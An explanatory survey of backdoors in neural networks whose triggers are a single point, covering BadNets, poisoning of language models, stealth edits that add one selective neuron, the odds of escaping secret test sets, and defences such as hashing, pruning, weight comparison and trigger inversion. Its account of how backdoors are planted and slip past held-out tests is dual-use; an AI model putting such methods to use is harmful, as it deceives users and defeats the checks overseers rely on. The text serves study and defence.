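# Defences against neural-network backdoors whose trigger is a single point

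## What a backdoor trigger is and when it counts as a single point

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A neural network is in effect a very large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into an output. Training fits its adjustable numbers, the weights, to a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so an extra one can go unnoticed, and a network that contains one passes ordinary tests.

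Triggers differ in how exact they have to be. Some still work when they are blurred, shifted or cut in half. Others are a single image, prompt or vector inside the network, and even close variants don't activate the backdoor. Many defences search for triggers, add noise to inputs or force the network to change its answers gradually. How well these work depends on how wide a range of inputs or internal vectors activates the backdoor.

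*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard image example. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of American traffic signs on data that included pictures of stop signs altered to show a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and labelled as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

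A language model can learn the same kind of rule. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target reply to agree with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, such a model answers Lima, but it agrees with the user's guess if the phrase comes before the question.

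Two numbers describe a backdoor of either sort. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For classifiers, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, since those would count as successes even without a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants a high ASR and unchanged clean accuracy. Khilar describes a working backdoor as having an ASR near 1.00 with clean accuracy still at about 0.88, the usual level for those models.

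Neither number measures how exact the trigger is. A sign detector that reacted to any yellowish blob and one that reacted only to a single shade of yellow could score similarly on both. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally on inputs with a similar-looking but wrong trigger. This accuracy stayed high in the paper's experiments.

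### Who controls what

A backdoor can enter a model through the training data or through the weights. In data poisoning, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training set and somebody else does the training. The model then acquires a learned trigger through ordinary training. This takes little access. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker with access to the weights can instead change them directly. Gu and colleagues allowed for a dishonest trainer who sets the weights by hand, although their own attacks used poisoned data.

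Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, sort the practical situations by what each side can touch.

| Situation | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on somebody else's data | The training set | The training set, the training procedure, the finished model and the way it runs |
| A developer pays an outside platform to do the training | The training set and the procedure | The finished model and the way it runs |
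| A developer adopts a finished model | The training set, the procedure and the weights | The way the model runs, and the weights if the developer has the files |

For defence, these reduce to two threat models. In the first, the training data is poisoned but the defender still trains the model, and so can clean the examples or add a penalty to the training objective. In the second, the defender receives weights from a party who may have done anything to them, and can only inspect them, retrain them on whatever clean data is available, or alter the inputs before they reach the model.

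How a backdoor is inserted also affects how wide its trigger can be. If the network learns the trigger from poisoned examples, the trigger's region depends on how the network generalises from them, which the attacker can influence only indirectly. An attacker who writes the weights can aim for any region the architecture can express. Khilar notes that all the proofs of undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who constructs the weights.

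### Patches, whole inputs, token strings and vectors

The trigger region is the set of all points, in input space or in the network's internal space, that set off the backdoor. A single-point trigger has a region so small that almost no other input falls in it. Researchers use "one trigger" and "one point" for several different things, most of which don't meet this definition.

A fixed patch is one point only in the space of possible patterns. Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping*, write the act of stamping it on an image as

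A(x, M, Δ) = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ,

where x is the image, Δ the pattern, and M a mask that equals 1 on the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere. Small colour images of the kind common in this research measure 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels fixes 27 of those 3,072 numbers and leaves 3,045 free, so every photograph in the world, shrunk to that size and stamped, lies in the trigger region. If the patch also works at any position in the image, there are 900 places to put it.

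Shrinking a patch trigger takes it further from being a single point, because a smaller patch fixes less of the input and so more inputs contain it. A one-pixel trigger therefore covers about the largest region of inputs that a patch can. Attacks with such small triggers can still be reliable. Gu and colleagues built a handwritten-digit recogniser whose trigger was one bright pixel in the corner, and when the attack turned one chosen digit into another, it failed on at most 0.09% of the images with that pixel. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of many attacks, likewise found that most of them succeed about as often with a single pixel as with larger triggers.

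A trigger that consists of one complete input comes much closer to a point. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) chose a single face photograph as the key to a face-recognition system. They added five noisy copies of it, labelled with another person's name, to a training set of about 600,000 images. They did this ten times with different keys. Each time, the system gave the wrong name to the key photograph and to all 20 new copies, in which random noise shifted each pixel value by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Presenting a different photograph as the key never worked. The trigger was therefore a narrow region around the key photograph, larger than a single point. Because the poisoned copies carried the same kind of noise as the test copies, the experiment cannot show how far the effect of one exact image would have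 spread.

It is harder to say whether a string of tokens counts as a single point. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input, and two different strings of them cannot be arbitrarily close together. A string's nearest neighbours are those with a token dropped, swapped or moved, and experiments with such edits give mixed results. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model in which three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch the output from English to French. In their original order, the words worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the other five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. The order of the tokens within each word did matter.

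Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested fragments of a five-token trigger and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model usually needed three tokens or more, and a third model responded much less to fragments. They saw no clear pattern by size. These results are slightly at odds with the high near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured, but Souly's team tested lookalike phrases rather than pieces of the real trigger. A backdoor can ignore lookalikes and still respond to fragments.

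Some triggers are not strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by fragments scattered across a conversation, or by the act of fine-tuning the model. Other triggers consist of a topic and a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, one was related to Harry Potter, and even that one would not have set off the backdoor. The paper is right to call the trigger region sparse, since a text is very unlikely to fall in it by chance, but the region is not a single point, because an enormous number of different prompts could express that obsession.

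The last candidate is a vector. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, and later layers turn these embeddings into further vectors. The spaces that contain these vectors are called latent spaces. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) include continuous embedding vectors among existing types of trigger, and they class manipulation of the embedding layer with attacks that need direct access to the weights. A vector trigger can literally be a point, with coordinates in a latent space. It may not match the embedding of any real token, and if it doesn't, no typed text would produce it at the embedding layer.

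A small region in latent space may still be easy to reach from input space, because a network maps many inputs to nearly the same internal vector. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) use the term "backdoor region" for the part of latent space into which a trigger moves its inputs. In image classifiers whose original trigger no longer worked after a defence, they found other patterns that produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time. Their definition is broad. One version includes every vector that the final layer assigns to the target class, so clean images of that class also fall in the region. Even so, a description of a trigger as "one point" needs to specify which space the point is in.

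### Region and radius in a two-pixel picture

The usual measure of a trigger's width is the trigger effective radius, from Zhu and colleagues. For a single input that carries the trigger, the radius is the size of the smallest change to the trigger part of the input that makes the model give a different answer. The radius of the trigger is the average over many such inputs.

A patch can be a single point in pattern space but not in input space, as an image with two pixels shows. Let each pixel have a brightness between 0 and 1, so that every possible image is a point in a square, with the first pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Suppose the patch sets the second pixel to 0.8. Pattern space is then the line from 0 to 1, and the patch is one point on it. In input space, the patch is the whole horizontal line at height 0.8, because the first pixel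 can have any value.

Training then tends to thicken the line. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a backdoor triggered by a single 3×3 patch, then searched repeatedly for patterns that set it off. They found a continuous set of them, many stronger than the original patch. In the toy picture, suppose any value from 0.7 to 0.9 now sets off the backdoor. The line becomes a band covering a fifth of the square, with an effective radius of 0.1.

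Now suppose that the trigger is one complete image, with the first pixel at 0.3 and the second at 0.8, and that it also works within a distance of 0.1. The radius is the same as the band's, but the region is a disc that covers about 3% of the square. If both radii shrink to 0.01, the band still covers 2% of the square, while the disc covers 0.03%. With thousands of pixels instead of two, the disc's share is smaller than the band's by many orders of magnitude. Because the radius measures only the shortest distance from the trigger to the edge of the region, a trigger with a small radius counts as a single point only if its region is small in every direction.

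A radius of exactly zero is impossible for an ordinary network. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the output would have to change infinitely fast at the trigger, but a neural network is a continuous function. This matters less in practice because image files store brightness in steps, usually 256, and a region narrower than one step in every direction holds only one storable image.

### Margin, steepness and invariance

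A region's minimum radius also depends on the margin and the Lipschitz constant. The margin is the difference between the scores of the chosen output and its rival. If a network gives "speed limit" a score of 4 and "stop" a score of 1, the margin is 3. The Lipschitz constant is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For f(x) = 5x, it is 5. If the margin at the trigger is 3 and can fall by at most 30 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.1 can cancel the backdoor. A very narrow trigger therefore requires a small margin or a steep function. Neither guarantees a narrow trigger, because a function can be steep in one place and flat around the trigger.

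Smoothness methods are defences that try to limit how steeply the output changes in every direction, while still allowing some change in each. They are easy to confuse with invariance methods, which keep the output the same under chosen changes to the input, such as mirroring a photograph or rewording a question, and put no limit on how it responds to other changes. In the two-pixel picture, the function 100·x₂ is invariant to the first pixel but extremely steep in the second, while 0.1·(x₁ + x₂) is smooth but invariant to neither pixel alone. The patch backdoor is also invariant to the first pixel, which is why its band runs the full width of the square.

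A defence that samples or averages the surroundings of an input can draw on many trigger inputs when the trigger region is a band, but perhaps none when it is a single point. Which defences act on narrow triggers, and which on wide ones? How much of this can be proved, first when the attacker controls only some of the training data, and then when the attacker supplies the weights?

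## How a network can react to one input and to almost nothing else

A single neuron can be enough to make a network react to one input and ignore nearly all others. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. A common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a latent vector z, weights w and threshold b, the output is

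max(0, w·z − b).

The neuron fires only in a half-space, the region on one side of the hyperplane w·z = b.

Although a half-space is infinitely large, it can pick out one point in hundreds of dimensions because it can contain almost no other data. In the two-pixel picture, the boundary is a straight line, and the images beyond it can fill a large corner of the square. Suppose instead that all latent vectors have length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and that a neuron fires on every vector that extends at least 0.5 in a chosen direction. The neuron fires on a quarter of the sphere's surface in three dimensions, but on less than a ten-millionth of it in 100 dimensions. This is because the vector's length is spread across 100 directions, so it typically extends only about 0.1 in any one of them.

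If the boundary lies just in front of the latent vector of one chosen input, the neuron fires on that input and almost no other. Its output can push the network towards the attacker's answer. The trigger region is the whole half-space beyond the boundary, so noise can move a vector deeper into it as well as out of it. The trigger still counts as a single point because almost no real input has a latent vector in that region.

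### The odds against a secret test set

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, calculated how likely such a change is to escape testing. In their scenario, the owner of a network keeps a secret validation set of M inputs, records the network's answers and later repeats the tests to check for tampering. The attacker can change the weights but knows nothing about the tests except an upper limit on M and the radius of a ball that contains their latent vectors. A stealth attack succeeds if the answer to the trigger changes and the answers to all M tests stay the same, within a tolerance that can be zero for a ReLU neuron.

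The proof relies on the attacker choosing the trigger's direction in latent space at random. Around each test input's latent vector lies a cap of unlucky directions, for which the new neuron might fire on that test too. The chance of landing in at least one of the M caps is no greater than the sum of their shares of the sphere. If the attacker can find an input with exactly the intended latent vector, the chance of success is therefore at least

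1 − M · [Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n+1)/2))] · (1 − h²)^((n−1)/2) / h.

Here n is the number of dimensions and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The number h, which lies between 0 and 1, grows as the attacker moves the trigger's vector towards the edge of the ball and moves the neuron's boundary closer to that vector.

With h = 0.3, 200 dimensions and 2,500 tests, the formula gives at least a 98% chance that the owner notices nothing. With 100 dimensions, the result is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound on the attacker's risk grows in proportion to the number of tests but falls exponentially as the dimension rises. At 200 dimensions, the owner would need more than 100,000 tests to cancel the guarantee.

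In any fixed number of dimensions, an attacker who can bring h close to 1 is almost certain to succeed. But the neuron's output then has to rise more steeply, because it must climb from zero over a shorter distance. With the settings Tyukin and colleagues used in one set of experiments, it rose from 0 to 50 over about a sixtieth of the ball's radius.

The guarantee also depends heavily on how closely the trigger's latent vector matches the intended one, and a real network may have no input that matches it exactly. The table gives the distance between the two vectors as a share of the intended vector's length, for 200 dimensions and 2,500 tests. The last column adds the assumption that the tests' latent vectors are spread through the ball and don't cluster too tightly.

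| Miss | Guaranteed chance of success, any test set | Guaranteed chance, well-spread test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | none | 88.6% |
| 0.20 | none | 14.8% |

### Tests on image classifiers

The team first tried the attack on a network that sorts the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They added one neuron, which read a layer of 128 numbers. Of 20 attempts, 13 succeeded, meaning the neuron did not fire on any of the 1,000 validation images. In the other seven, at least one validation image made it fire. The conditions were hard for the attacker because, on average, only about nine of the 128 numbers were non-zero for an image, which left far fewer than 128 usable dimensions.

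On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the neuron had 200 inputs and the validation set held 2,475 images. The attack succeeded in all 20 attempts when the team added a neuron and in 17 of 20 when they replaced an existing one. The new neuron did not activate on the validation set in any of the 20 cases, so the three failures probably came from the loss of the old neuron. Before the attack, the network classified 14 of the 20 trigger images as the digits from which the team had made them, so most of the triggers weren't images that it already misclassified.

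The MNIST attacks did better than the theory could guarantee. Their misses ranged from 18% to 44%. For the first trigger, the bound allowed a 15.6% risk of discovery per validation image, which makes it useless for seven or more images. Even with perfect precision, the bound would have allowed a risk of about 0.05% per image, too much for a guarantee over 2,475 images. Real latent vectors evidently leave more empty space than the worst case the proof must cover. However, the experiments involved only a few dozen attempts on two small networks, so they are weak evidence of exact success rates elsewhere.

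### Prompts on a sphere

Language models suit this kind of trigger. Many of them rescale their latent vectors before each processing block, which places the vectors on a sphere, apart from a fixed stretch and shift. A half-space then cuts off a cap of the sphere around one prompt's vector. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this on two transformers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and on a state-space model, Mamba 1.4B. They use "stealth edit" for a weight change that alters the response to a chosen prompt, and "stealth attack" for a malicious one. In their experiments the cap reached 5.7 degrees from the trigger's vector.

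The attacker has an easier task here than with images. They can build the neuron around the vector that the chosen prompt actually produces, so the prompt's vector matches the neuron's target exactly.

How many other prompts fall in the cap depends on how the model spreads their vectors over the sphere. The number of coordinates is a poor guide, because the vectors may occupy only a small part of the space. Sutton and colleagues therefore use a separability-based intrinsic dimension, n, which depends on how often two randomly drawn vectors x and y are hard to separate:

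n = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ).

The angle brackets denote the dot product. When δ is 0, the condition holds if x extends at least as far as y in y's direction. For two random numbers between −1 and 1, this happens a quarter of the time, because they have the same sign half the time and x has the larger absolute value in half of those cases. The formula then gives n = 1, as it should for a line. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, it gives n = d.

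On a sphere, no vector extends further in y's direction than y itself, so the definition needs a slightly negative δ. For a cap with an angular radius of 5.7 degrees, Sutton and colleagues choose δ so that the condition holds exactly when x and y are within 11.5 degrees of each other, the width of the cap from edge to edge.

This leads to a short proof. Let p be the chance that a random prompt makes the neuron fire. Two independent prompts both do so with probability p². In that case both vectors lie in the cap, so they are within 11.5 degrees of each other, and by definition the probability of that is 2^(−(1+n)). Hence p² can be no larger than this, and

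p ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2).

If n is 40, p is at most 2^(−20.5), or about 7 in ten million. A tester trying random prompts would need at least 1.03 million of them for an even chance of setting off the neuron, and would still have to recognise the response as wrong.

The measured dimensions are much lower. At layer 18 of GPT-J, n was 16.7, so p is at most about 0.2%. That guarantees only that an even chance of discovery takes at least 320 random prompts. Sutton and colleagues report ceilings on p of 0.05% to 0.48% for one layer in each of the three models, on two sets of prompts.

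Actual rates were far below the ceilings. The team built neurons for 1,000 different edits and ran them on documents from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. None fired on any of 9,710 documents in Llama 3 or 8,640 in GPT-J. In Mamba, the average rate was 1.6 per 10,000. Selectivity was worse in early layers, where intrinsic dimension is low, and best about halfway through the models.

Sutton and colleagues planted attacks whose triggers were prompts with random typing errors. They excluded any trigger that also worked when spelled correctly. Other misspellings of the same prompt rarely made the neuron fire. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that refuses a request for a free car but agrees when the request contains particular typos. The experiments with fragments of a five-token trigger showed that triggers learned from poisoned data can be much less exact.

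### Why held-out tests miss the trigger

Testing on held-out data estimates how often a model misbehaves on inputs like those in the test set. If 10,000 independent tests find no misbehaviour, the rate on such inputs is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A single-point trigger could still exist, however small this upper limit is. The attacker doesn't need the trigger to turn up by chance, because they can enter it deliberately.

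Benchmarks show at most the side effects of removing the neuron that the new one replaces. When Sutton and colleagues replaced a neuron in GPT-J, its accuracy on a small science-question benchmark fell from 48.90% to 48.44%. It fell by the same amount when they only switched off the old neuron. The edited model predicted text from the Pile as well as the original did, to four decimal places.

Detectors that look specifically for altered answers have a similar limitation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of editing language models, notes that these methods require a set of inputs to examine. They can't detect an altered answer to a prompt that nobody thought to include.

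### The same selectivity in benign editing

Sutton and colleagues developed the method partly to correct false answers without disturbing the rest of a model. They put 10,000 corrections into a single added block, and at least 99.8% of them worked in each of the three models. They also compared single stealth edits with single edits made by ROME, an earlier technique that changes facts stored in a model. After a stealth edit, the model was 0.07% to 0.08% less likely to produce text that the original had produced, compared with 3.6% to 6.8% after an edit with ROME.

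A related use is to identify stolen models. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds selective neurons to image models as watermarks that only the owner knows how to activate. No ordinary image in the paper's staining tests activated the watermark as strongly as the owner's trigger did. A defence that made stealth attacks impossible might therefore prevent both precise repairs and such watermarks.

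### Narrower layers and lower intrinsic dimension

Since the attacker's guarantee improves with dimension, Tyukin and colleagues suggest replacing wide layers with a larger number of narrow ones. Their experiments suggest that this would hinder attackers rather than stop them. When they confined the MNIST attack to between 30 and 40 dimensions, successes fell from 20 to 10 with an added neuron and from 17 to 8 with a replaced one. When they then moved the triggers' latent vectors twice as far out, successes returned to 20 and 17. They restricted the attack instead of retraining the network with narrower layers, so this is only an indirect test of the defence.

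Another suggested defence is to make precise triggers harder to find, for instance by hiding the gradients that guide the search. The guarantee depends heavily on precision, but the MNIST attacks worked with misses of up to 44%. This defence helps even less with language models, because the attacker can start from a prompt and build the neuron around its vector.

For language models, the corresponding proposal is to lower the intrinsic dimension, n. Sutton and colleagues remark that training affects n, and that this may prove useful. Lowering n from 16.7 to 8 would raise the upper bound on accidental activation from 0.2% to 4.4%, but more prompts would not necessarily activate the neuron. The bound covers every possible trigger, including those whose vectors lie close to many others, and an attacker can choose one that lies far from ordinary prompts. An attacker who adds a whole block can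 also shift the vectors before they reach the neuron. At layer 18 of GPT-J, the space that Sutton and colleagues shifted in this way had an n of 16.7, compared with 13.9 for the space used by an earlier editing method.

Lower intrinsic dimension may also have a drawback. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated dimension in other ways and found that it correlated strongly with how unpredictable the text was to the model. Perhaps a model needs the extra dimensions to represent text whose continuation is uncertain, although a correlation can't establish that.

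### Pruning redundant neurons

An attacker who wants to keep the network's size unchanged needs a neuron whose removal has little effect on the network's answers. Networks often have many such neurons. In one 128-neuron layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Tyukin and colleagues could remove any one of 85 neurons without changing any answer on the validation set. Removing one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of the answers. As a defence, they propose pruning, which means deleting redundant neurons before releasing a network.

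Pruning leaves an attacker fewer spare neurons to replace, but even small layers can have them. In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks at each of five layer widths and removed from each network the neuron they ranked as most expendable. Validation answers stayed the same in more than 90% of networks with 400 neurons in the layer, and in more than 60% of those with 10. When removal did affect the smaller networks, the damage tended to be easier for the owner to notice. Pruning before release also doesn't prevent an attacker from adding a neuron later.

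A defender can instead prune the model after receiving it, by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean data. This should remove a neuron that fires only on the trigger, but it also removes neurons that respond to rare, legitimate inputs. An attacker can also avoid it. Sutton and colleagues, in their 2025 work on watermarks, describe a version of the backdoor that adds the selective response to a neuron the network already uses. That neuron is active on ordinary inputs, so a search for inactive neurons won't find it, and deleting it would damage the model.

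### Hashing and comparing the weights

The most dependable of the proposed defences is hashing, which doesn't involve the geometry. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one weight changes the code. If a trusted developer publishes the code, anyone who downloads the model can check that nobody has altered it since. Tyukin and colleagues suggest running such checks while the model is in use. Hashing can't help if the developer is the attacker or if somebody tampered with the model before the developer computed the code, because the code will then match the backdoored file. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from legitimate fine-tuning, since both change the weights.

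A defender who has a trusted earlier version of the network can compare its weights with the current ones. If the only change is a stealth edit to existing weights, the defender will spot the altered neuron immediately and can restore the original. Fine-tuning makes the edit harder to find because it may change millions of other weights.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts the main directions of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. In one backdoored model, a single direction cleanly separated prompts that contained the trigger from those without it. According to Khilar, the method flags 56% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, but only for behaviours that appear in the data used to calibrate it. A single-point trigger is unlikely to appear in that data, which seriously limits the method's use against such triggers.

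Khilar's own method needs no triggered examples. It compares the suspect model with its base and with several clean fine-tuned models, then ranks every token by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When an attacker changed the training to avoid the layers the method examines and disguised the gap, it found none of 16 backdoors. All these triggers were learned, and the method looks for individual tokens, so it may not find a neuron that responds to the latent vector of a complete prompt.

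Researchers have recently tried to find edits without the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer the inserted answer from an edited weight matrix, which worked in 88% to 99% of cases on familiar kinds of fact. They also reversed edits by removing the strongest directions from the matrix, which restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases for GPT2-XL but only 63% for Qwen2.5. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method that reverses chosen edits and keeps others, as long as there aren't too many.

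Attackers can disguise edits of this kind too. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to recover the subjects of edits from the change in the weights, and compares it with a simpler method based on the model's output scores. In one test on Llama 3 8B with 100 edits, the simpler method found 66% of the subjects without camouflage and none with the strongest camouflage.

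These studies mostly concern ROME and related methods, whose edits affect the processing of every input to some degree. A stealth edit also makes a simple change to each matrix it alters, replacing one row or one column, so it might be detectable in the same way. The main experiments on stealth edits still come from the group that devised them, and nobody appears to have tested whether the newer methods in these studies can detect or reverse one.

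## How wide learned triggers are and whether a search can find them

Stealth attacks have narrow triggers because the attacker builds the neuron that way. Data poisoning produced wider triggers in the image classifiers that Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested in *Backdoor Smoothing*. The networks' answers were more stable around triggered images than around clean ones. This is surprising because a photograph of a dog with a small patch in the corner looks almost the same as the other dogs in the training set, so labelling it "cat" would seem to make the network learn a tiny exception among them.

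### Noise around a triggered image

Grosse and colleagues measured stability with a quantity they call W. They made 250 copies of an image, added random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and recorded the class that the network gave each copy. If pₖ is the share of copies in class k, then

W = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

W is the entropy of the classes given to the copies. It is 0 if every copy gets the same class, about 0.69 if the copies split evenly between two classes, and about 2.3 if they spread evenly over ten. Noise would destroy a single-point trigger and leave an ordinary noisy picture, so W should be about the same as for a clean image.

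The team planted patch triggers in networks that classify photographs from CIFAR-10 or small greyscale pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. W was much lower for images with a working trigger than for clean images, especially when the noise was weak. Patches not used in training did not lower W. A statistical test on the W values distinguished working triggers from unused patches with an AUC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. (The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The Fashion-MNIST networks in this test were trained on more than 50,000 examples, of which only about 250 were poisoned.

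Triggers that worked more reliably also had flatter surroundings. The correlation between W and the trigger's accuracy was −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 across 79 on Fashion-MNIST.

Because the noise covers the whole picture, a low W can mean that the trigger tolerates changes to itself, that the rest of the image no longer affects the network's output once the trigger is present, or both. In the two-pixel picture, W combines the band's thickness and length. The CIFAR-10 result may also exaggerate the contrast, because the team deliberately stopped training those networks early, at about 60% clean accuracy, and a poorly trained network is probably less confident on clean images.

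### Trigger inversion, step by step

If a trigger works over a wide region, a defender may be able to find it without seeing a poisoned example. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search a trained model for a pattern that acts as a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the classic method in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They reasoned that in a backdoored model, a change no larger than the trigger moves any image into the attacker's class, while reaching any other class should take a larger change. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images.

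The method treats each class t in turn as the possible target. It stamps a pattern Δ on the clean images through a mask M, using the formula A(x, M, Δ) from the first section, and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

Σ ℓ(t, f(A(x, M, Δ))) + λ·‖M‖₁.

The sum runs over the clean images x. The loss ℓ is large when the network f gives a stamped image some class other than t. The second term is the size of the mask, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture from class t, which would work on any network.

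The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which the objective falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats until the objective stops falling. Such methods usually let the mask take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so that the objective changes gradually. A network with ten classes yields ten candidate triggers. If nine of them cover 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth covers eight, an outlier test flags the tenth class as the attacker's target.

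Comparing sizes is essential because clean networks also have patterns that push most images into a chosen class. When Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on networks with and without backdoors, every pattern it produced sent all the training images to the intended class. The network's output was also as flat around these patterns as around real triggers. A pattern that works is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless it is unusually small.

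Zhu and colleagues, who introduced the trigger effective radius in *Gradient Shaping*, report that inversion methods won nine of the 11 rounds of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models. Inversion can still fail on a wide trigger if the trigger doesn't have the form the search assumes. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

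### Why gradient search misses narrow regions

A gradient describes only the slope at the search's current position. If the trigger region is narrow, the slope at most starting points does not lead towards it, so the search needs many starts. It also needs short steps, or it may jump over the region. In the two-pixel picture, if the search moves along the pattern axis in steps of 0.05, it cannot miss a band from 0.7 to 0.9 but has only a 40% chance of landing in one from 0.79 to 0.81. Shorter steps make the search slower and more likely to stop at a different local minimum.

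Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the objective is a line made of straight pieces. At each step, the search is either inside the trigger's basin or outside it, and once inside it stays there. The formula they print for the chance of success contains an error, since it can give a negative probability after a single step. Their two-state model leads to a simple correct one:

1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ.

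Here s is the share of the search range that the basin occupies, q is the chance that a step from outside lands in it, and n is the number of steps. If s is 10% and q is 1%, the chance of finding the trigger in 100 steps is 67%. If the basin is ten times narrower and s and q both fall tenfold, the chance is 10%. Real searches do better than this wherever the slope extends beyond the trigger region. But they take place in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where narrowing a region in every direction shrinks its share of the space much faster than shortening a line segment does.

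### The radii of ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues also used an optimiser to measure the effective radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks included BadNets, which uses a fixed patch; LIRA, in which the attacker finds the trigger by optimisation; and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. They then ran Neural Cleanse on ten backdoored and ten clean networks per attack.

Attacks with a larger radius were easier to detect. The squared correlation between radius and AUC was 0.60, so differences in radius account for about 60% of the variation in detectability. This figure is very imprecise because there were only ten attacks, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The attacks also differ in ways other than width. For example, a warp fits the mask-and-pattern formula badly, so Neural Cleanse might fail to recover one even if its region were wide.

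The BadNets patch always had a much larger radius than the main task, whose radius is the smallest change that alters the answer on a clean image. This makes sense if a coloured square is a much simpler feature to learn than a dog. The trigger's tolerance varies with the kind of change. In one network with a BadNets trigger, the ASR was 74.6% under the most severe change in brightness but only 6.9% under the most severe change in contrast.

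An attacker can shrink the trigger's radius without losing attack success, but if it is smaller than the main task's radius, a defender can add noise that disables the trigger and leaves clean predictions unchanged. An attacker who wants to avoid both defences therefore has to aim for a middle range of widths, much wider than a single point.

### Poisoning aimed at one image

Learned triggers come closest to single points when the attacker targets one particular image. *CLEAR* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) studies networks trained to misclassify a chosen picture, for example one photograph of a car as a cat, with no patch that can be added to other pictures. In a small network trained on toy data, the class boundary bent around the chosen example, forming what the paper calls a pocket.

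Neural Cleanse failed to detect this kind of backdoor. The patterns it recovered looked like those from clean networks. The method looks for one pattern that works on many images, and this backdoor doesn't have one, so a finer search would not have helped.

The team's own method looks for the pocket. It takes the latent vectors of five clean images from one class and moves them until each is still in that class but their average is in another. If z₁ to z₅ are the five vectors and z̄ is their average, it minimises

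L = L_class + L_centre + (α/5)·Σ‖zᵢ − z̄‖².

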